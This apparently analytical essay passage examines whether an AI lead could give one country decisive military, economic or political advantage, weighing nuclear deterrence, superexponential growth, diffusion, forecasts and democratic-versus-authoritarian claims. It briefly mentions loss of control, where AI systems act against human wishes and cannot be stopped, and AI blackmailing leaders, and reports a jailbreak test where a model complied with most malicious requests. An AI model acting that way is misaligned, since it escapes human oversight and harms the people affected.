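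A disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks of weapons almost simultaneously. The attacker would depend on thousands of pieces of equipment working as planned and could never rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys to make this harder. Fearon also reports a colleague's suggestion that, if AI made submarines detectable throughout the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines to inland waters such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, out of reach of anti-submarine forces.

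If a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can destroy many cities. This calculation assumes the ten attempts are independent, which they might not be. A new detection method that worked on one submarine would probably work on the others, which would raise the chance of destroying all ten. But one overlooked flaw in a method the attacker had never fully tested could also let all ten survive, leaving the attacker's own cities exposed to retaliation.

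Fearon thinks missile defence is even harder. The other side can use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. A desperate country could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance. Deterrence would survive in that case, but in a much more dangerous form.

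Countries can defend their nuclear command systems against cyberattack by disconnecting them more thoroughly from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes to authenticate messages. The effects of a successful attack would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombing or overthrow the government before the other side recovered.

These answers are persuasive about the difficulty of a reliable first strike but weaker about timing. A country can introduce printed codes and decoys quickly, but new submarines and torpedoes take years, and a country that doesn't know what its rival's secret models can do may start too late. Fearon accepts that improved first-strike prospects could set off a costly and dangerous arms race. He offers no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, except to say that nuclear weapons might not then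 be among the country's five biggest problems.

Fearon concedes more about conventional war, where a country could gain a great deal in the short run if its AI could find every flaw in its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications and sensors. For example, better targeting might help China knock out American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His argument also hardly applies to countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. AI could thus let the leading country win a war or coerce weaker countries without giving it control over its main rival.

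### How rivals could catch up

The follower doesn't have to match the leader's research if it can steal the result. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels for AI developers, only the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced government. In mid-2025 they placed AI companies at levels 2 to 3 and doubted that a few months of quick fixes would raise them to 4 or 5. Stolen weights could erase much of a lead overnight, while distillation recovers less but doesn't require a break-in.

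Theft has limits. A country that steals a model needs enough chips to run it and enough skill to improve it, and will soon fall behind again if it can do neither. A country with a seventh of its rival's compute could run far fewer copies of the same model. AI may also help companies secure their systems. Still, a leader that wanted a decisive advantage would have to keep its best models secret for as long as it took to use them, while giving enough people access to make them useful.

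Physical production gives rivals more time. An AI might design an excellent drone in an afternoon, but a country then has to build factories, obtain materials, produce the drones and train its forces to use them. Fearon therefore thinks the most important military effect of AGI may depend on who uses it to make weapons production radically more efficient. That involves political and organisational problems as well as technical ones, so the country with the best models isn't necessarily best placed to do it. The United States leads in AI models, but China is far ahead in industrial robots.

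Cyber operations are the main exception, since software can spread without a factory. If AI gives one country a decisive advantage at all, it will probably be through cyberattacks that work before the victim notices them. But a country that loses its networks for a week still has its territory, its army and perhaps its submarines, so the attacker would need physical force to make the advantage last.

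### Does being first pay?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether racing, which they define as acting mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, serves a country's own interests, leaving aside what is good for the world. They model the choice as a game between two countries, score each outcome, and then change the scores to reflect their objections. The scores are illustrative, so only their order matters.

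| Outcome | Score for country A, as supporters of racing see it | Score after the objections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only A races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 |

In the original version, A does better by racing both when B holds back (4 instead of 3) and when B races (2 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters believe. They lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe.

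Part of their case for the first change concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that one country gets far ahead. Such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop them. A country that loses control of its AI doesn't dominate anyone, however advanced the AI is. This is a good objection to assuming that the fastest developer automatically gains its AI's power, though it is weaker if the developer solves the control problem in time.

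The new scores support a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that racing is in nobody's interest. If B holds back, A now gets 3 whether or not it races. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse for A and is sometimes better, so a cautious government might still choose it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no opponent is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival substantially less likely to do so. They take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race.

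The case for restraint would be stronger if racing alone scored less than 3, the score for mutual restraint. A lower score is reasonable if the lone racer also seriously risks losing control of its AI and has only a small chance of a lasting advantage. A government that disagrees would have to explain how it expects to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons.

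## Could a country win by taking a larger share of the world economy?

A country that can't defeat its main rival might still outgrow it. Tom Davidson explains how in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. If the leading country in AI eventually produced more than 99% of the world's output, he argues, it would have a decisive strategic advantage without having attacked anyone or broken any international norm. Davidson calls his conclusions speculative and doesn't consider military responses, including nuclear deterrence.

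### How a larger economy could pull away

Economists usually measure output as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. In recent history, countries have doubled their GDP roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their GDPs stays constant. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and it still will be in 2100 if both grow by 2% a year.

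Davidson argues that AGI could end this pattern once AI can do physical as well as mental work. A country can already use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more people to operate them. With AGI and good robots, it could build workers too. Those workers would produce more output, which the country could use to build more workers, and so on. Growth would become superexponential, meaning the growth rate would keep rising.

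He illustrates this with an equation for a country's output after t years:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the country's starting output. The equation follows from assuming that a country's growth rate is a constant, k, times its current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. In the table, two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01 a year.

| Year | Output of A | Growth rate of A | Output of B | Growth rate of B | Ratio of A to B |
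| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 1.33 | 1.3% | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.67 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 100% | 1.96 | 2% | 51 |

At year 50 the equation gives A an infinite output, so the equation can only describe growth before physical limits slow it. In the same year B reaches an output of 2, A's starting point. B follows A's path a constant 50 years behind. The ratio of A's output to B's rises because A grows by a larger and larger factor in the same number of years, just as a six-month lead in AI becomes more valuable when the doubling time falls.

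The argument also works with less extreme numbers. Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its follower's, which at 3% growth puts it about 14 years ahead. If growth speeds up in both countries until output doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times the size of the follower's. He thinks AI and robots could eventually double in weeks. But he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. Without a large speed-up, the leader doesn't pull away.

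### Why the leader would need half of the world economy

The table leaves out trade between A and B. Countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could still trade among themselves, and under the equation their combined 75% would grow three times as fast. Davidson therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

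He considers it plausible that AI could raise the United States' share of world output to about 70%. He bases this figure on a comparison with Britain, whose share he says rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States now produces $1 of output for every $3 produced elsewhere. Multiplying the American figure by eight gives a ratio of 8 to 3, or 73% of the total. The same method takes China from 20% to two-thirds.

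However, Davidson's footnote covers the years from 1500 to 1900, when Britain's share rose from 1% to 8%. Well over half of that period came before the industrial revolution, which began around 1760. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share at about 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870, a threefold increase. If American output tripled relative to everyone else's, it would equal the rest of the world's combined, which is exactly half of the total and not enough. The 70% figure is best read as an illustration of a very large gain.

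A bloc of countries could reach a majority of world output sooner than a single country could. Davidson counts the United States (25%), the EU (15%), Japan (4%), the United Kingdom (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%), which add up to 50.5%. This thin majority depends on converting each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. If economists adjust for lower prices in poorer countries, the American share is about 15% and the bloc falls well short of half.

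### Could the leader keep its technology to itself?

No country makes everything it needs. The United States depends on ASML's lithography machines for advanced chips, and would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to replace them. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would cause large losses, but thinks a leading country might be willing to bear them. In his example, the United States already produces more than half of the world's output, and the end of trade cuts every country's output to a third of what it was. The United States still produces more than half of the new total. Other countries would know this, so they might agree to trade on American terms. The United States could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell. If output doubled every year, it would recover quickly even from a large loss.

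This example works only because every country loses the same proportion of its output. Suppose instead that the United States starts with 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the other countries, which still have ASML, TSMC and most of the world's factories, lose one-third of theirs. American output falls from 60 to 20 and everyone else's from 40 to about 27, which leaves the United States with 43% of the total. A bloc that included the Netherlands and Taiwan would be in a much stronger position than the United States alone.

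Davidson is most uncertain about diffusion, the spread of technology to other countries. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which is partly why Japan and China grew so quickly in the 20th century. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leading country would have to prevent theft and model distillation, and keep other countries from buying a new robot and taking it apart to copy it.

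The leader's own companies would make this harder. AI can supply mental work, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI teaches German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories. The American and German companies both profit, but the robots are in Germany, where they can build more robots. The US government could ban such deals, but that would make Americans poorer and give Chinese AI companies new customers.

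Davidson sees two ways a country might accept these costs. A small group could seize power and use obedient AI to control the economy, or the United States and its allies could extend their export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The allies would have a reason to hesitate, because their success would set a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He replies that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold the bloc together, that AI might help its members make binding promises, or that they might take the risk anyway. A single country would have less to fear, since its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away. The reply about ideology is weaker than he suggests, because in 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on the EU, Japan and Canada, all democratic members of his bloc.

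A country might also gain share by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals. If each country took space resources in proportion to its GDP, their shares wouldn't change, but a temporary lead could become permanent. The leader would gain share only if being first let it take nearly everything, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

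He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. Chinese models are now only months behind American ones, which shows how hard it is to stop diffusion even in software, and the United States would have to stop it in factories and robots too.

### Does the country that uses AI best gain the most?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that diffusion at home decides which countries rise. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well alongside other inventions. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy gains more than the country that invents it or dominates the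 newest industry. He relies on three historical cases, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, discuss with him:

- Britain led the first industrial revolution because it trained many ordinary engineers, partly through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and they took machines into one trade after another.
- Germany had the best chemists in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries.
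- Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies used computers more widely, and productivity in the United States rose rapidly in the 1990s.

Ding believes the United States is well placed to win on diffusion in AI too, because it has a broad base of software engineers and its businesses readily adopt new technology. He thinks American policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China, and he particularly criticises them for turning away Chinese students, who add to the supply of engineers. Ding's book came out a year before China's AI Plus policy, which aims at the kind of diffusion he recommends, but he repeated his assessment afterwards.

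His critics find the history more convincing than the guidance he draws from it. Daniel Drezner notes that people mostly recognise a general-purpose technology in hindsight, and that its benefits can take decades to arrive, far longer than a politician's term. David Kang argues that Japan failed to catch up mainly because it had far fewer people than America. China has four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match the size of its economy. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan came closer than Kang suggests. Japan's GDP reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s, compared with about 65% for China today.

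Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception because it can replace workers and copy itself. Ding and Davidson disagree on this question. If businesses need thousands of trained people to make AI useful, the country with the best schools and most adaptable companies has the advantage. If AI can reorganise a business by itself, that advantage shrinks, and the best models and the most chips matter more.

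Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. For example, AI may make drug discovery much faster, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a new drug takes three years to discover and seven to test. A country whose AI made discovery instantaneous would still wait seven years for the drug. A country with weaker AI that cut discovery to one year and reformed its trials to take four would have it in five. Kapoor and his colleagues don't think the delays are fixed, so they want researchers to study such reforms. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025).

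Leading AI companies still help their home country. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, a country with such companies, top researchers and easy access to capital is better placed to build data centres and turn inventions into products. The United States has these advantages and also adopts technology faster than Europe, so its success can't show whether the advantages or the faster adoption matters more. Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026) reports research that links Europe's slower adoption of AI to its lower investment in information and communications technology, a gap that began long before chatbots.

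### What economists forecast

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers asked whether AI would cause a second one. The council collected estimates of how much AI would raise GDP, mostly over about ten years, which ranged from around 1% to 45%. Over a decade, an extra 1% adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, Goldman Sachs' estimate of 7% adds about 0.7, and 45% adds almost 4. The council largely left AGI out of its analysis, although it cited a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI does every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year.

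AI investment added 1.3% to American GDP at an annualised rate in the first half of 2025, and the council also argued that this seemed to rule out the lowest estimates. But those estimates concern productivity, and the 1.3% came from company spending on things like data centres, which counts towards GDP whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive. Most of the estimates also cover only the United States or the world as a whole, so they don't show whether one country will pull ahead. An exception is a study by Alonso and colleagues, cited by the council, in which rich countries pull away from poor ones if AI mainly replaces unskilled labour.

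Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2%. Economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, their median growth forecast was only 3.5%, with a range from 1% to 7% for 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title, the economists expected slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back.

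The survey ended in February 2026, and AI has improved very quickly since then, so 14% now looks low. The forecasts that assume rapid progress are more useful, because they don't depend on how likely rapid progress is. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people, so the number of human workers and researchers limits growth. In "Agent World", AI can replace workers and researchers, and companies can make more copies of it as computing gets cheaper. Each AI agent does the work of one to ten people in ordinary production. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different assumptions and calculated average growth.

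| Forecast | Assumption about AI | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | What they actually expect | 2.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Rapid progress by 2030 | 3.5% |
| Sytsma, baseline | No contribution from AI | 1.8% |
| Sytsma, Tool World | Assists people | 2.0% |
| Sytsma, Agent World | Replaces people and copies itself | 5.8% mean, 4.6% median |

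On average, the Agent World economy is about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World economy by 2045, but a few simulations with explosive growth raise this average. At the median growth rates, it would be about 1.7 times as large. Sytsma makes generous assumptions, including that developers solve the safety problems and that electricity is not a limit. He also labels several of the most important inputs as speculation, so Agent World is better evidence of what could happen than of what will happen.

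The American share of world output also depends on growth elsewhere, so these forecasts don't show what it will be. If the rest of the world grows by 3% a year, the United States would have to grow by about 8.8% a year for 20 years to raise its share from 25% to 50%. At Agent World's mean of 5.8%, its share would reach 36%, and at the economists' 3.5%, only 27%. At the 2.5% that economists actually expect, it would fall to 23%. Other countries will use AI too, and the faster they grow, the harder it is for the United States to gain share.

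### Who receives the gains?

GDP includes everything a country produces, even when the profits go abroad. Foreign investors own roughly a fifth of American shares, and the Japanese company SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. In Ireland, an extreme case, foreign technology and drug companies record so much profit that the statistics office publishes a separate measure of national income, which is well under two-thirds of GDP. GDP could also overstate the national income of a country full of foreign-owned data centres.

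Users abroad also gain. If a German manufacturer pays an American company €1 million for AI that saves it €5 million, €4 million of the benefit stays in Germany. How much the American company can charge depends on competition. If Furman is right that customers can switch easily, prices will stay low. Poorer countries may gain less. Karger and colleagues cite work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who argue that AI could concentrate profits in the richest economies and close off the ways poorer countries used to catch up.

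For most citizens of the leading country, wages matter more than profits. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, writes that higher productivity usually lowers prices and raises wages. But AI that replaces workers could weaken the link between productivity and wages. In the survey's rapid scenario, the American economy is 25% larger in 2050 than economists otherwise expect. Workers' total pay would be no higher as a result if they received 48% of national income instead of 60%. The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks the most plausible outcome is that workers' share falls even as productivity rises.

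The surveyed economists also expected rapid progress to reduce the share of adults working or looking for work from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing around half of the decline, or 10 million jobs. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of American wealth, a level last seen in 1939. Governments can tax and redistribute some of these gains, but Sytsma (2025) warns in *Managing AI's Economic Future* that competition between the United States and China may spread AI through the economy before governments have worked out their policies.

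### Is a larger share good for citizens?

A country's share of world output can rise while its people become poorer than they could have been. Suppose a country and the rest of the world each produce 100 units. If the country sells its AI freely, its output rises to 130 and everyone else's to 160, so its share falls from 50% to 45%. If it keeps the AI to itself, its output rises to 110 and everyone else's falls to 90, so its share rises to 55%. A government that wanted the largest share would keep the AI, even though its citizens would have 20 fewer units of output than if it had sold the AI freely.

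People can get richer while their country's share of the world economy falls. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the EU's share of world GDP fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025 and describes this as Europe's decline, but the average European became much richer over that period. The share fell largely because China, India and other poor countries grew faster, which made Europeans worse off only where they lost jobs or influence as a result. A large share doesn't guarantee high incomes either. If China matched American GDP with four times the population, the average Chinese person would produce only a quarter as much as the average American.

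Relative size matters for some things. A country with a larger economy can pay for a larger army and has more influence over trade rules. If Davidson is right about explosive growth, a country that falls far enough behind might never recover its influence. These are good reasons for a government to keep its economy from becoming small and dependent, but they don't justify making its people poorer to hold others back. AI is an economic success for citizens if their incomes and security improve, and that can happen in the United States and China at the same time.

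## Would one country's lead be a victory for its political values?

Some supporters of an American lead care less about military or economic dominance than about which political system AI will strengthen. One of the fullest versions of their case is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues much the same in three essays from 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology* (January), *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June) and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September).

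### The case for a democratic lead

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The country with the most capable AI sets the rules and norms for how others use it.
2. AI makes repression cheaper and harder to resist.
3. An authoritarian leader would export its methods or force them on other countries.
4. A democratic leader would not.

Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead, democracies set the rules, and Chinese AI companies have few customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, roughly as they are now, and cheap Chinese data centres give Beijing influence across poorer countries. Anthropic accepts that the competition has no definite end, so winning means holding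 an advantage long enough to shape how the world uses AI.

Bauschard (2026), a writer on education and debate, writes in the essay *The Race to What?* that by September Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down, but argued that democracies could do so only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allowed.

Anthropic would profit if Washington took its advice, because chip controls and action against distillation would weaken Chinese competitors that sell similar models for less. In January, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that critics were pointing to the company's $200 million Pentagon contract. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that when the September essay appeared, Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. This commercial interest is a good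 reason to check each premise of the company's argument against evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Does the leader set the rules?

Anthropic expects better models to attract customers, allies and researchers, who then adopt the leader's standards. It also argues that American developers take more care with safety. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models with a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get around safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a serious difference in safety practice, but it has little to do with democracy, because an authoritarian government also has good reason to stop people from building biological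 weapons.

Countries can also set rules without having the best technology. The European Union's privacy law of 2018 changed how American internet companies operate, and many other countries copied parts of it, although Europe had no search engine or social network to rival theirs. China is behind in AI models, but according to a UN transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres praised its 2023 governance initiative as a message of "commitment and leadership".

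Anthropic concedes that China could make up for having weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling cheap AI abroad. If so, a few months' lead at the frontier matters less than which models people around the world use and whether those models spread political values.

### Do models carry their makers' politics?

Chinese models apply their government's restrictions on discussing Chinese politics. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the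 five American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

Switching to English made less difference than switching to a model from another country, so foreign users face these restrictions too. Weaker technology alone can't easily explain why the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the difference.

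Most of their models date from 2023, but newer ones behave similarly. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models' role in information operations, compared requests involving claims critical of China with requests on harmless political topics. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of those critical of China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 complied at a rate 64 percentage points lower for the China-critical requests, partly because a filter on the company's service blocked 55 of the 200 prompts. Claude Opus 5 complied with more of the China-critical requests (83%) than the harmless ones (70%).

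The censorship in Chinese models is narrow, however. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that these models were about 62 percentage points more likely to refuse a request about a political activity when it concerned China than when it concerned somewhere else. As a group, they showed no distinctive pattern of refusing political requests in general. Someone in Nairobi might therefore get help organising a local protest from a Chinese model that would refuse to discuss one in Beijing. Such restrictions protect the Chinese government from criticism, but they give Kenyan users no reason to prefer one-party rule.

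Some users can also remove a model's censorship. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes earlier research that traced DeepSeek-R1's censorship to the model's weights. Downloading the model therefore doesn't remove the censorship, but anyone who has the weights can retrain them. Perplexity, an American search company, did this with R1 within a month of its release. Customers who use a model through a Chinese company's own service don't have that option.

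American models have political leanings as well. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, then asked each model how favourable its own descriptions were. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, peace and equality. But American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values, and the language of the question also affected the answers. Someone who chooses an American model therefore gets one company's outlook, which may differ a good deal from another American company's.

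It is less clear whether any of this changes what users believe. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, cites evidence that messages written by AI can shift political attitudes about as much as those written by people. But it also describes models that adapt to the user's ideology, which would reinforce users' existing views more than spread the developer's. The best evidence would come from following people in a third country for several years to see whether using Chinese or American AI changed what they wanted from their government, but none of these studies did that.

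### Would an authoritarian leader spread repression?

The premise about repression is the strongest of the four. Amodei argues that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. East Germany employed roughly 90,000 full-time secret police for about 16 million people, or one for every 180. Even so, when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces did not fire. AI could read everyone's messages with far fewer employees, and armed drones could follow orders that soldiers might refuse.

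Repression doesn't require the world's best AI. China used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang years before today's models existed. A model only has to be good enough to sort messages by political opinion, and Chinese models probably already are. An American lead of 24 months would delay the Chinese government's access to a new capability by about that long. Amodei himself writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. Most of the political benefit of an American lead would therefore have to come outside China.

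Anthropic states that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats abroad stifle dissent, though it offers no measurements. Independent research partly supports the claim. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 63 countries and from American companies in 32. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues reported in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import such technology from China, particularly in years of unrest. They found no similar bias in AI imports from the United States.

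Both studies predate the latest AI and concern sales to governments that wanted the technology. A police force can buy Chinese cameras whether or not an American company has the best chatbot. The buyer's citizens may still face repression, but from their own government.

Conquest would be a different matter. In September Amodei warned that Chinese projects with an AI lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the argument incomplete. He asks which capability China would lead in, by how much, and whether the lead would survive the next model release. He adds that the need for factories and trained forces would slow any leader in AI. If AI became powerful enough to remove that limit, he sees no reason to assume that any government would still control it.

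Some critics also object that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own citizens, while the danger it poses to other countries depends on how aggressive it is. The distinction is sound, but it gives Taiwan little reassurance, because China claims the democracy as its own and has not ruled out taking it by force. A Chinese military advantage could decide which political system people there live under. The United States, protected by nuclear weapons and two oceans, is much safer.

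### Would a democratic leader behave better?

Amodei does not assume that a democracy's lead in AI would be a victory for its political values. In January, he listed the actors most likely to misuse AI to gain or keep power, and he placed democracies with advanced AI after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. If AI lets Chinese officials rule without the cooperation of large numbers of police and soldiers, it could do the same for American officials. The stronger the case that AI makes repression easier, the less anyone can rely on a democracy to remain one after it takes the lead.

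He answers that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", such as mass surveillance and propaganda at home. In June he proposed banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stopping the government from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. These are sensible safeguards, but Congress would have to pass them, and being ahead of China doesn't make that more likely. The US Department of War has already clashed with Anthropic over the company's refusal to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

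Critics of AI nationalism argue that the contest itself damages liberal values. A government that sees AI as a national struggle has reasons to keep research secret, turn away foreign scientists, bind companies to the military and treat calls for caution as help for the enemy. The Cold War gives this argument mixed support. Loyalty investigations drove thousands of Americans out of government jobs. But in the case that ended legal school segregation, the US government told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was hurting the country in its contest with communism. Rivalry can push a democracy to live up to its values, but relying on it to do so seems unwise.

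A democracy that led in AI might also interfere abroad. Amodei wants democracies to empower their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He presents this as defence, and a country under attack, such as Ukraine, has a strong claim to such help. But covert action to weaken another country's government is hard to reconcile with the premise that a leading democracy would let other countries choose for themselves.

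### What Chinese officials say they want

The fullest recent statement of China's official position is Xi's (2026) speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. The position it sets out differs from the one China's critics describe. Xi called for open source and sharing, for keeping AI "always under human control", for protecting the diversity of civilisations and for a larger role for the United Nations. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which presumably refers to restrictions such as the American chip controls. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and said China would enable 30 countries to use an AI weather-warning system.

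The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). At a press conference on 16 July, Lin said that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and never sought hegemony. He dismissed as lies a report on Chinese and Russian authoritarian influence by the National Endowment for Democracy, an American organisation. China's action plan of July 2025, which appears in Digital Watch's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, promises to help countries develop AI "based on their own national conditions".

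The political value in these documents is sovereignty, meaning that each government decides how to use AI in its own country. Many kinds of government can accept this, including democracies that resent American pressure. It also suits rulers who don't want foreigners asking how they treat their citizens. Xi spoke of a "people-centered approach" but did not mention privacy, free expression or individual rights. He wanted "humanity's common values" to shape AI, while Chinese law requires "core socialist values" at home. Official statements are good evidence of what China offers other governments, but not of what it would do with a large lead.

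Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks Anthropic's approach makes it harder to find out whether the United States and China can cooperate. In The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, he writes that the company merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China, a combination he calls "analytically unstable". The more dangerous AI appears, the stronger the case for denying it to China, and the more reason Chinese officials have to see American laboratories as part of a national security project. They may then distrust safety proposals that would have benefited both countries.

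The reaction to Amodei's September essay fits this account. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. Two days later, a Chinese spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Beijing might have objected to the chip controls whatever reason Amodei gave for them. Distrust has not ended official interest in safety, however. China's minister of state security recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, and the two governments agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, according to PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

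Triolo prefers an idea from Chris Lehane of OpenAI, that the United States use its lead to build an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, potentially including China. Anthropic also supports talks on safety but believes they are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. They disagree about whether a large American lead would make Chinese leaders more willing to bargain or more afraid of what the United States would do with it.

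### Values imposed, spread or defended

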